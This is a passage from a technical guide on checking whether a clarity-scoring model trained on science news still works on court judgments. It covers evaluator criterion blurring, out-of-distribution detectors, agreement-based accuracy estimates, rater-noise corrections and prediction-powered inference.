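The publisher might compare full judgments with the short summaries that some courts write for the public. If the summaries did not have lower energies on average, that would count against the clarity model. Almost perfect separation would also be suspicious. If the summaries are clearer by one standard deviation, a random summary will be clearer than a random judgment about 76 percent of the time, so a model that ranks the summary as clearer 99 percent of the time is probably responding to the format. It would be better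 to compare a judge's early drafts with the final versions, because they share a subject and an author. When groups differ in many ways, the publisher can match documents with equal criterion ratings, as in the comparison of articles and judgments, to see how much of the gap does not reflect clarity.

The publisher can also check whether the scores predict how well students understand the judgments. Students could read judgments with different energies and answer questions about what each court decided and why. If the energies predicted how well students answered no better than the judgment's length and the difficulty of the legal issue did, that would count against using the model for a casebook. The comparison needs to include difficulty because judges often write long, careful judgments about hard questions, and students may do badly on those however clear the writing is.

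This test should include judgments the model would have rejected. Suppose scores and students' results are both normally distributed and correlate at 0.50 over the whole archive. If the publisher tests only the top-scoring tenth, the correlation falls to about 0.23 because those scores vary so little. A publisher that looked only at its finished casebook could wrongly conclude that a useful model had failed.

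However, an outcome is also a proxy. Students may answer badly because they were tired or the questions were poor. The health algorithm predicted future costs accurately but still measured need poorly. A successful prediction therefore supports the clarity model only to the extent that the outcome depends on clarity.

### When evaluators blur separate criteria

A model may fail the discriminant test because the language model that rated its training documents did not distinguish the criteria in the first place. Suppose that clarity $C$ and plausibility $P$ are unrelated, each with variance 1, but that an overall impression $H$ with variance $h$ affects both labels:

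$$L_C = C + H, \qquad L_P = P + H$$

If the impression $H$ is unrelated to both qualities, the labels correlate at $h/(1+h)$, where $h$ is the variance of $H$ divided by the variance of each quality. The correlation is 0.5 when these variances are equal and 0.8 when the variance of $H$ is four times as large. Models trained on these labels will learn the impression along with the named qualities. This may be especially easy when several scoring heads use the same vector, as in OmniScore.

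In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' ratings track the named criteria. They damaged texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and had the models rate the results. Damage to one aspect also affected ratings of others. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer and colleagues (2025) studied language models that judge answers on a benchmark called Arena-Hard Auto. They report correlations above 0.93 among most of the judges' criteria. At 0.93, one criterion accounts for 86 percent of the variance in another. Some of this overlap may be real, since an answer from a stronger system is often better in several ways, but correlations this high leave very little room for separate judgments on each criterion.

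Asking about each criterion separately may help. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about a conversation, one at a time so that its answer to one would not affect the next. A small network then used all the answers to predict how a particular human judge would respond. On a four-point scale of overall satisfaction, its typical error was below 0.5, half that of GPT-3.5's unadjusted ratings. The network did poorly when it used only GPT-3.5's answer about overall satisfaction, so the other eight answers evidently added information and GPT-3.5 had not reduced everything to a single impression.

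But the same method can also weaken discriminant validity, because the network predicts each criterion from the answers to all the questions. Its prediction of a conciseness rating may depend partly on GPT-3.5's answer about naturalness. This can improve accuracy on conversations similar to the training data, where conciseness and naturalness are correlated, but fail on conversations where they aren't.

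The averages that Alam and colleagues publish show why blurring is hard to detect without human ratings. GPT-4.1 clearly distinguished clarity from informativeness, giving their training summaries an average of 4.31 for clarity but only 1.62 for informativeness. Its average ratings for clarity and plausibility, however, correlate at 0.97 across the six types of task in the training data. The same calculation for the human ratings of the six test sources gives 0.93, so a high correlation isn't enough to show that a language model is blurring two criteria. Six averages also can't show how the model or the humans rated individual texts.

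The publisher can make a better comparison with ratings of individual judgments. Separate panels of teachers might rate the judgments for clarity and formality, with a correlation of 0.50 between the two sets of ratings. If the language model's ratings of the same judgments correlate at 0.90, it is probably failing to distinguish clarity from formality, unless the teachers' ratings are very unreliable. A clarity model trained on the language model's ratings would then be unlikely to pass the discriminant test.

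### Why the tests must be repeated in the new domain

A clarity model that passes all of these tests on science news could still fail them on court judgments. For Messick, whether a score keeps its meaning across groups and settings is a permanent empirical question. The correlations in the matrix depend on the documents as well as the model. The team might easily show that the model can tell clarity from formality in science news, where some of the clearest writers are informal. They would learn little from this about court judgments, where clarity and formality may nearly always occur together.

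The test materials don't transfer well either. An edit that leaves a news article's clarity unchanged can make a court judgment less clear. For example, replacing a repeated "the second defendant" with "Mr Hall" or "the driver" would please a science editor but could confuse a lawyer. A better energy for the edited version would be acceptable in a news article but a mistake in a judgment. Lawyers therefore need to check which edits preserve a judgment's clarity before the publisher uses them in the tests.

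The size of an effect can also vary by subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, rewriting raised average scores in every subject area, but the increase was particularly large for books and literature, where nearly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median for the originals. A publisher of literary essays that relied on the average for the whole web would underestimate the effect of style.

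Old results can still help decide what to test first. If adding subheadings to science articles lowered their energies without making them clearer, the publisher should suspect the same fault with court judgments, because subheadings look much alike in both. A good result on science articles is less informative, because they hardly ever contain numbered paragraphs, Latin phrases or dissenting opinions, so it can't show how the model responds to them.

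## Warning signs that need no new labels

The tests of meaning in the last section need people to rate or edit court judgments, which is expensive. The legal publisher already has the judgments and their scores, and can use them to check whether the judgments resemble the science articles that the clarity model was trained on. It can't tell from them whether the scores are right, although several methods can estimate this by making an extra assumption.

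### Telling old documents from new

Suppose the publisher collects 1,000 of the team's science articles and 1,000 judgments, and trains a classifier on 800 of each to tell them apart. It then tests the classifier on the other 400 documents. If the two collections were alike, the classifier would be right about half the time, give or take 5 percentage points. The test documents must be new to the classifier, a precaution Afrin and Shihab did not take in their audit.

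In this case the classifier would probably be right nearly every time, since a single word such as "appellant" is enough to identify a judgment. That accuracy would show the collections differ, but not that the difference affects the scores. The publisher can delete citations, case numbers and party names and retrain the classifier. It can also train the classifier on the clarity model's vectors instead of the words, because a difference that the encoder doesn't represent can't affect the score.

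Low accuracy would be more informative. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the best possible classifier on equal numbers of old and new documents. No property of a text can then be more common in one collection than in the other by more than $2A-1$. If the clarity model sorts documents into clear and unclear, and the same text deserves the same label in both collections, its error rates satisfy

$$|\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}| \le 2A - 1$$

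The error rates differ by at most 10 points when $A$ is 55 percent, but they could differ by as much as 98 points when $A$ is 99 percent, so the limit is useless just when the publisher needs it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) repeats this common criticism of limits based on the distance between two collections. Even a low accuracy doesn't guarantee that the error rates are close, because a better classifier than the publisher's might separate the documents more easily.

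### Distance from the training examples

Measuring distance from the training articles can flag individual documents as unfamiliar. The publisher runs every training article through the encoder and keeps the vectors, then measures the distance from each judgment's vector to the nearest one. To interpret a distance such as 9.1, the publisher also measures how far some held-out science articles are from their nearest training articles. If only 30 of 1,000 held-out articles are farther away than 9.1, a judgment at that distance is more unusual than about 97 percent of science articles.

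*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) uses this percentage as one part of a detector for text. It computes the percentage separately for each category of held-out documents and keeps the lowest. A document farther away than every held-out example gets zero.

The result depends on which documents the encoder places close together. A judgment in a patent dispute over a vaccine may be close to articles about vaccines, even though no article is structured like it. If the publisher averages the vectors of a long judgment's 24 segments, much of what is unusual about each segment cancels out, and the average may look more ordinary than any of them. It would be better to measure each segment separately.

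### Two energies with different meanings

Many detectors use an energy that has little to do with the energy of a dimension model. They start from a classifier with $K$ categories, which gives each category an output $z_k$ before converting the outputs into probabilities. The detection energy, also called free energy, is

$$E_{\text{det}}(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature, often 1. The largest output dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly minus the largest output. Familiar inputs tend to produce at least one large output and therefore a low energy.

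Suppose a clarity classifier has two outputs, one for "clear" and one for "unclear". Its dimension energy, which is low for clear documents, is the "unclear" output minus the "clear" output. With $T = 1$, the two energies might be:

| Document | "Clear" output | "Unclear" output | Dimension energy | Detection energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article scored clear | 8 | 2 | −6 | −8.0 |
| Article scored unclear | 2 | 8 | 6 | −8.0 |
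| Judgment scored clear | 3 | −3 | −6 | −3.0 |
| Judgment scored unclear | −3 | 3 | 6 | −3.0 |

Adding 5 to both outputs lowers the detection energy by 5 without changing the dimension energy. Swapping the outputs changes only the sign of the dimension energy. A low dimension energy is therefore not evidence that a document is familiar, nor is a low detection energy evidence that it is clear.

The formula also needs a model with more than one output. With a single output $z$, it reduces to $-z$, so a team that applied it to an ordinary regression model would get the clarity score with its sign reversed and would flag every unclear document as unfamiliar.

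Detection energy includes a constant that training leaves undetermined, as do the raw energies in Rajwal and colleagues' study of hypotheses. Training therefore doesn't directly control the overall energy level, which the detector relies on. Researchers have observed that this level often differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but the loss doesn't require it to.

Some categories may also get large outputs whatever the input. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting each category's average output on familiar data before computing the energy. Gursoy and Mansard tested detectors on images with small alterations designed to change the classifier's answer. Several strong detectors did little better than chance with at least one of four image networks, and which detectors failed varied by network. Combining the corrected energy with two other signals gave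 the best average separation on all four. However, the alterations were not designed to fool the combined detector, and the experiment does not show how it would do on court judgments.

### Disagreement among separately trained models

A team can train several clarity models on the same ratings and compare their scores for each court judgment. If one model gives a judgment 1.8 and another gives it 4.2, at least one is badly wrong. Models that agree on a score of 3 may still share a mistake.

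Let two models' errors have the same average, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. True clarity cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other, and half the average squared difference is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}E\big[(S_1 - S_2)^2\big] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.9 on science articles, this comes to 0.10. On judgments, both models might penalise long sentences, raising $\sigma^2$ to 3 and $\rho$ to 0.97, which gives 0.09. The models would then disagree slightly less than on science articles, although their error variance has tripled.

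Dimension models usually start from the same pretrained encoder, so they risk agreeing too much on new data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared ways of making fine-tuned models differ. Models that differed only in the order or subset of their training data agreed too much on new data. Starting each model with a different random scoring head worked better.

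The rate at which two classifiers disagree can be a very poor estimate of their error rate. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tested this estimate with pairs of text classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The resulting accuracy estimates were off by an average of 17.9 percentage points on Amazon reviews and 16.7 on online comments. A likely reason is that the paired classifiers made some of the same mistakes.

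### Why texts and scores can't reveal accuracy

Suppose a model gives four court judgments clarity scores of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4. If law teachers rate them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model has ranked them perfectly. If the teachers instead rate them 5, 4, 3 and 2, it has ranked them backwards. The texts, vectors, scores and disagreements between models are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer about whether the ranking is right, and must be wrong in at least one case.

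Afrin and Shihab's proof about calibration uses the same reasoning. Garg and colleagues prove a general version for classifiers. Even with complete knowledge of the old documents and their labels, and of the new documents without labels, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new documents unless they also assume how labels depend on text in those documents.

Two common assumptions can give different answers from the same data. Suppose half the old documents have short sentences and half have long ones, and that 90 percent of the short-sentence documents are clear but only 30 percent of the long-sentence ones are. A model that calls every short-sentence document clear and every long-sentence document unclear is right about 80 percent of these old documents. In the new collection, only 20 percent of documents have short sentences.

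Under covariate shift, the 90 and 30 percent stay the same. The model is right about 90 percent of the short-sentence documents and 70 percent of the others, which gives

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.74$$

Under label shift, 75 percent of clear documents and 12.5 percent of unclear ones have short sentences, as in the old collection. Only 12 percent of the new documents can then be clear, since $0.12 \times 0.75 + 0.88 \times 0.125 = 0.2$. The accuracy is

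$$0.12 \times 0.75 + 0.88 \times 0.875 = 0.86$$

The unlabelled documents fit both answers equally well.

Lawyers are unlikely to rank judgments in exactly the reverse order, and the argument doesn't imply that the two worlds are equally probable. But we judge one more likely because of what people know about lawyers and legal writing, and we couldn't learn that from any number of unlabelled judgments. A partial reversal is quite plausible, for example if the model gives judgments lower scores for the repeated terms that lawyers find precise.

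### Estimating accuracy with an extra assumption

Garg and colleagues propose a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new documents from its confidence, such as the probability it gives to its chosen category. Suppose a clarity classifier is right about 85 percent of held-out science articles. The team sets a confidence threshold that 85 percent of those articles exceed, say 0.72. If 60 percent of court judgments exceed 0.72, the estimated accuracy on judgments is 60 percent. The method depends on the share of documents above this fixed threshold still matching the accuracy on the new documents.

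The average error was 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and 7.1 on online comments, far lower than with disagreement. The method did worse when categories contained subtypes absent from training, which is closer to the publisher's problem. On four image collections, its average errors were 4 to 10 points with familiar subtypes and 7 to 18 with new ones. Garg and colleagues also show in a simple model that the method overestimates accuracy if the strongest genuine cues disappear from the new data.

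Baek and colleagues use agreement between classifiers in a more careful way than simply equating disagreement with error. Earlier researchers had noticed that when they plotted many classifiers' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data, the points often fell close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often falls on nearly the same line:

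$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, which makes the lines straighter. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a team can use it to estimate $a$ and $b$, then use those values to estimate accuracy on the new documents from accuracy on the old ones.

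Suppose one pair of clarity classifiers agrees on 90 percent of articles and 80 percent of judgments, and another pair agrees on 80 percent of articles and 67 percent of judgments. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of −0.33. A classifier that is 85 percent accurate on articles should then be about 73 percent accurate on judgments. A real estimate would use many more pairs.

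Where the pattern held, the average error was 2 points or less. The method also provides a warning when the pattern fails. On a collection of cancer-tissue images where accuracies didn't fall on a line, agreements didn't either. A line explained 26% of the variance in accuracy and 23% in agreement, compared with more than 97% for the datasets where the pattern held.

But this warning depends on the observed link between accuracy and agreement, which may not hold in both worlds. If every judgment that lawyers call clear in one world is one they call unclear in the other, the classifiers still agree equally often in both. The estimate is therefore 73 percent in both worlds, but the accuracy is 73 percent in one and 27 percent in the other.

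Later work found less extreme failures. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when labels are noisy, models that are more accurate on old data can be less accurate on new data. In experiments with linear models, accuracy on old and new data rose together when the labels were clean, but the relation reversed as the share of wrong labels grew. The reversal also required other conditions, including sensitivity to irrelevant features. A clarity model that learned from a language model's imperfect ratings, and that may respond to sentence length, could well meet these conditions.

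Fine-tuned language models can also follow the agreement pattern if the team makes them differ in the right way. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* measured the average percentage error of the estimates on two question-answering datasets and one of sentence pairs:

| How the models differed | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
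|---|---|---|---|
| Random scoring heads | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of training data | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Parts of training data | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

These are encouraging results for text, though the tasks had definite right answers and clarity ratings don't.

The broadest test so far, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), is much less encouraging. It compared ten methods, including the confidence threshold and agreement, on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods predicted performance well when the shift was an artificial corruption, such as added noise, but they generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier papers relied heavily on artificial corruptions, which helps explain their better results. Only two of the 29 datasets contain text, so the benchmark can't settle how well the methods work on documents. But a move from science news to court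 judgments is a natural shift, so the publisher should treat any estimate from these methods as a rough guess.

### What a text detector accepts and rejects

Schmaltz's detector combines distance with two other signals. To compute the similarity $q$, it sorts the training documents by distance from the new one and counts how many in a row, starting with the nearest, have the same label as the new prediction and were classified correctly. If the nearest document fails this test, $q$ is zero. With $d$ for the distance percentage, as a number from 0 to 1, and $z_i$ for the output for category $i$, the probability is

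$$P(i) = \frac{(2+q)^{d z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{d z_c}}$$

Suppose the "clear" output is 2 higher than the "unclear" output. A document with $q = 20$ and $d = 0.9$ then has a 0.996 probability of being clear. With $q = 3$ and $d = 0.5$, the probability is 0.83. With $d = 0$, it is 0.5 whatever the outputs are. The detector then accepts only predictions that pass thresholds chosen on labelled documents of the familiar kind.

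Schmaltz trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews and tested them on 1,583 further reviews and 4,750 social media posts. Each rule in the table except the first is designed to be 95 percent accurate on the answers it accepts. All the rules use Mixtral, an open language model, with or without a small added network.

| Rule | Reviews accepted | Accuracy | Posts accepted | Accuracy |
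|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything from the detector's network | 100% | 96% | 100% | 77% |
| Mixtral's own probability | nearly 100% | 93% | 99% | 68% |
| Probability from a standard added network | 87% | 99% | 10% | 87% |
| Probability from a Bayesian added network | about 87% | 99% | about 12% | 96% |
| Schmaltz's detector | 74% | 99% | about 2% | 95% |

Judged by Mixtral's own probabilities, 99 percent of its answers on the posts passed, but a third of those were wrong. Schmaltz's detector kept its accuracy close to the target by rejecting about 98 percent of the posts. But its network had classified about 77 percent of the rejected posts correctly, so it handled most of these unfamiliar documents well. A legal publisher that strictly followed such a detector might have almost nothing left for its casebook.

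The Bayesian network accepted about six times as many posts as Schmaltz's detector, and its overall accuracy was similar, but it was right on only 79 percent of the posts it accepted as negative. Schmaltz wants 95 percent accuracy within each category as well as overall, and his detector came much closer to that.

His second task shows the opposite error. The classifiers learned to tell true statements from false ones using short sentences built from templates. A language model wrote the 245 test statements, and people checked them. They look equally simple, so a reader might not notice any shift. Yet when a standard network added to Phi-3.5, a smaller language model, answered with at least 95 percent confidence, it classified only 40 percent of the false statements correctly and labeled the rest true.

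With Phi-3.5, Schmaltz's detector accepted only about 29 statements, or 12 percent. It classified all of them correctly, but none of them was false. With so few statements, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10 percent. With Mixtral, the detector found no thresholds that met the 95 percent target on the familiar statements, and it rejected everything.

Small changes to familiar text can also cause large errors. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put a typing error in 5 percent of the words in MMLU's exam questions. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 percent, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the errors. Answering exam questions is a different task from scoring clarity, but scanned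 judgments often contain a few misread letters, which could also distort the publisher's clarity scores.

Even a better detector can't catch a difference in what readers want, though it might catch typing errors. Suppose a court's press summary reads just like a science news article and says a driver was "found guilty" of negligence in a civil case. A science editor would find this clear, but a law teacher would mark it down because civil courts find people liable rather than guilty. The summary would be close to the training articles, its detection energy would be low, and separately trained models would probably all give it a high score. Schmaltz acknowledges that his detector needs outside information to handle concept shift.

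## Checking and correcting scores with a small labelled sample

The legal publisher can't tell from texts and scores alone whether the clarity model works on court judgments, so it has to pay people to read some. A 12,000-token judgment is about 9,000 words and takes a law teacher roughly 40 minutes to read. If two teachers each read 200 judgments, they will spend more than 250 hours in total.

### Setting up the audit

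The publisher should first write down which documents the audit covers and how it will use the scores. "Court judgments" is too vague, but if the publisher specifies the 10,000 judgments of one court, from which an editor will read the top-scoring tenth, it knows which documents to sample and which errors matter most. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) recommends fixing the rubric, the blinding and the list to sample from before anyone examines the results. Lonkar is writing about AI agents that modify themselves, but the advice applies here because a publisher with disappointing results may be tempted to redefine clarity.

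A plain random sample of 200 judgments would include only about 20 from the top tenth. The publisher can get more by dividing the archive into bands by score and sampling at random within each band. The results might look like this:

| Score band | Judgments | Sampled | Average rating minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest half | 5,000 | 50 | −0.2 |
| Next 40% | 4,000 | 50 | −0.5 |
| Top 10% | 1,000 | 100 | −1.0 |

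The unweighted average of the 200 gaps is about −0.68, because half the sample comes from the top tenth. Weighting each band by its number of judgments gives the correct average for the archive, −0.4. Rank agreement needs similar weights. The table also shows that the scores are one point too high for the judgments the publisher plans to use. If a detector that works without labels has flagged some judgments as unfamiliar, they can form their own band.

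Gaudeau reports that researchers generally take it as given that two or more people should rate each document independently. The teachers shouldn't see the model's scores or know which band a judgment comes from, since a teacher who sees a 4.2 may well give a 4. For the same total number of ratings, rating each judgment twice gives a less precise estimate of the average gap between clarity and score. If the true gap has a variance of 0.3 across judgments, and each rating adds an error with a variance of 0.4, then 400 judgments rated once give the average gap to within 0.08, while 200 rated twice give it only to within 0.10. But at least a random part of the sample needs two ratings so that we can measure how well the teachers agree.

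The individual ratings are also worth keeping, because an average can hide disagreement. In Gaudeau's illustration, two essays have the same average mark, but the raters agree much more closely about one than the other. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as 1, 3 and 5. If the 5 comes from a practising lawyer and the 1 from someone who teaches first-year students, both may be right about their own readers, and a single average would be misleading.

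Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement on yes-or-no labels. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two teachers who each call 70 percent of judgments clear would agree on 58 percent by chance. If they agree on 80 percent, kappa is $(0.80-0.58)/(1-0.58)$, or 0.52.

The publisher can then compare the scores with the ratings, testing order, level and meaning separately because a single figure may not show which has failed. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a standard measure in essay scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A model that ranks every judgment correctly but scores them all one standard deviation too low has a QWK of 0.67. So does a model whose scores have the right average and spread but a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings. Recalibration would fully correct the first model but wouldn't improve the second. To test meaning, the publisher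 needs other evidence, such as paired edits of a few dozen judgments and formality ratings from a separate panel.

### Correcting for rater noise

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) uses a standard model of rater error, in which the rating from rater $j$ is the document's true score plus a random error:

$$R_j = T + e_j$$

The true score is the average that a very large pool of similar raters would give. If the errors are independent, the only thing two raters' scores have in common is $T$. The correlation between them therefore equals $k$, the reliability of a single rating. The average of $J$ ratings has a higher reliability:

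$$k_J = \frac{Jk}{1+(J-1)k}$$

If two teachers' ratings correlate at 0.6, their average has a reliability of 0.75, and adding a third teacher would raise it to 0.82. A model's correlation with the two teachers' average can be at most 0.87, the square root of 0.75. Dividing the observed correlation by this maximum corrects for noise in the teachers' ratings, so an observed correlation of 0.50 suggests a correlation of 0.58 with the true scores.

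Comparisons between genres can be misleading without this correction. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) shows that the quality of the human ratings strongly affects the usual measures of performance, so results based on ratings of different quality aren't comparable. For example, a model's scores might correlate with true clarity at 0.80 in both science news and court judgments. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 for news and 0.5 for judgments, the observed correlations will be 0.72 and 0.57, and the model will seem to perform worse on judgments.

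Loukina and colleagues propose a measure that allows for rater error, the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E\big[(T-S)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Here $S$ is the model's score. Nobody can observe the true score $T$, but two ratings per document are enough to estimate PRMSE. Suppose the squared difference between two teachers' ratings averages 0.8. Each rating then has an error variance of 0.4, and their average has an error variance of 0.2. If the averages have a variance of 0.8 across judgments, the true scores have a variance of 0.6. If the model's squared distance from the teachers' averages is 0.6 on average, its mean squared distance from the true scores is 0.4, and PRMSE is $1 - 0.4/0.6$, or 0.33.

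Despite this poor-looking result, the model is as close to the true scores as a single teacher, whose rating also has a squared error of 0.4. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison with a second human rater. It is a more useful standard than a fixed pass mark, and Casabianca and colleagues, in a report for the testing organisation ETS, say no PRMSE value is widely accepted as high enough.

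### What a small sample can show

With 100 judgments, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.34 to 0.63. The usual method transforms the correlation $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

then adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ and transforms both ends back. The next table compares this with the precision of the average gap between rating and score, for gaps with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both columns assume a plain random sample.

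| Judgments | Interval for a correlation of 0.50 | Margin of error for the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.05 |

A sample of 100 is easily enough to detect that scores are half a point too high. It is also enough to distinguish a useful ranking from a worthless one, but not to determine whether a model with a correlation of 0.50 is better than one with 0.45. Correcting for rater noise widens the interval further. With a reliability of 0.75, the interval of 0.34 to 0.63 becomes 0.39 to 0.73, and the reliability is also estimated from the same 100 judgments.

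Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels for each group in a comparison and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. These sample sizes are reasonable for correcting averages but much too small for judging how well a model ranks documents.

### Correcting an average

The publisher might want to know the average clarity of the whole archive. The average model score is precise but may be biased, and the average of 200 ratings is unbiased but imprecise. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines them. It averages the scores of $N$ unlabelled documents and adds the average gap between rating and score on $n$ labelled ones:

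$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - S_j)$$

The 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{Y-S}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{Y-S}$ is the standard deviation of the gaps and $\sigma_S$ that of the scores. Suppose 10,000 judgments have an average score of 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. On a random sample of 200 labelled judgments, the average gap is −0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate is $3.1 - 0.4 = 2.7$, plus or minus 0.07. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, the 200 labels alone would give a margin of 0.15, and it would take about 920 labels to match the combined estimate.

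This example is flattering, because its standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.91 between scores and ratings. With a correlation of 0.50 the margin would be 0.14, and with 0.30 it would be 0.16, slightly worse than ignoring the model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the scores a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda(\bar{S}_N - \bar{S}_n)$$

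Here $\bar{Y}_n$ and $\bar{S}_n$ are the average rating and score on the labelled documents, and $\bar{S}_N$ is the average score on the others. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the labels. At a correlation of 0.30, the best weight is about 0.4. This brings the margin just below 0.15, so the scores no longer widen it, but they make it only slightly narrower than using the labels alone.

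Arawjo gives a formula for how many labels such a combination is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

where $N$ is now the total number of scored documents and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores and ratings. With 200 labels out of 10,000 documents, a correlation of 0.50 makes them worth 265. In Arawjo's simulations, the gain became worthwhile when $\rho^2$ was about 0.4, which is a correlation of 0.63, and practically disappeared below 0.2, or a correlation of 0.45. An observed correlation of 0.50 from 100 judgments is compatible with either case.

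The method also works for shares. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that it gives unbiased estimates for yes-or-no labels at any sample size. Suppose the model classifies 40 percent of the archive as clear. In a sample of 200 labelled judgments, it classifies 26 as clear that the teachers labelled unclear, and makes the opposite mistake on 6. The net error is 20 in 200, so the corrected share is 30 percent, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. The labels alone would give a margin of 6.4 points, so even a model that matches the teachers' labels 84 percent of the time saves little labelling here. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search engines, where people label single documents but researchers want an average over queries.

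All these guarantees need labelled documents that represent the archive, so ratings of science articles are unsuitable. They also need labels that nobody has used to train or adjust the model. Arawjo considers it cheating even to change a language-model judge's prompt informally after looking at where the judge disagrees with the human labels.

Scores need correcting even when they agree closely with human ratings. Suppose two courts write equally clear judgments, but the model scores one court's judgments 0.2 higher because they are more formal. With 500 judgments from each court and a standard deviation of 1, the difference is more than three standard errors, so it is highly statistically significant. Yet a shift this small barely affects the overall correlation with human ratings, which could still be above 0.9. *Beyond correlation* (2024) makes the general point that machines tend to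 make systematic errors, which measures of rater agreement are not designed to detect.

In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected rating-scale scores found false differences most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on most measures, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. A consistent bias looks more significant when the judge's scores contain little random noise. For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa reduced the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 tests could still find false differences about 37 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. Arawjo deliberately simulated strong biases, so these rates may not be typical, but they are good evidence that high agreement doesn't remove the need for correction. To compare the two courts, the publisher would need a labelled sample from each.

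Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but does not validate individual scores. In the main example, subtracting 0.4 from every score would make the archive's average right, but the differences between individual judgments' ratings and their corrected scores would still have a standard deviation of 0.5. A judgment with a corrected score of 3.1 could have a rating of 2.2 or 4.0.

### What alignment can add

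With enough labels, a team can also try to improve the individual scores. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested this with RULERS, which scores texts with an unmodified language model. RULERS turns a rubric into a fixed checklist. The model answers each item, quoting the text as evidence where possible, and its answers produce scores for several traits. An alignment step then fits a regression that predicts human labels from these scores, and adjusts the results to match the distribution of human scores.

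Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with asking the language model for an overall score, and applied the same alignment procedure to that score. The table gives QWK on new texts, with GPT-4o mini as the language model.

| Texts | Direct score, no labels | Direct score, 100 labels | Direct score, 200 labels | RULERS, 100 labels | RULERS, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
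| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

One hundred labels improved the direct scores on every kind of text, but another hundred added almost nothing. On school essays, RULERS reached 0.69 with only 50 labels, far above the direct score with 200. On summaries, RULERS did worse than the aligned direct score with 100 labels. With 200 it did better, but only by about the sampling error.

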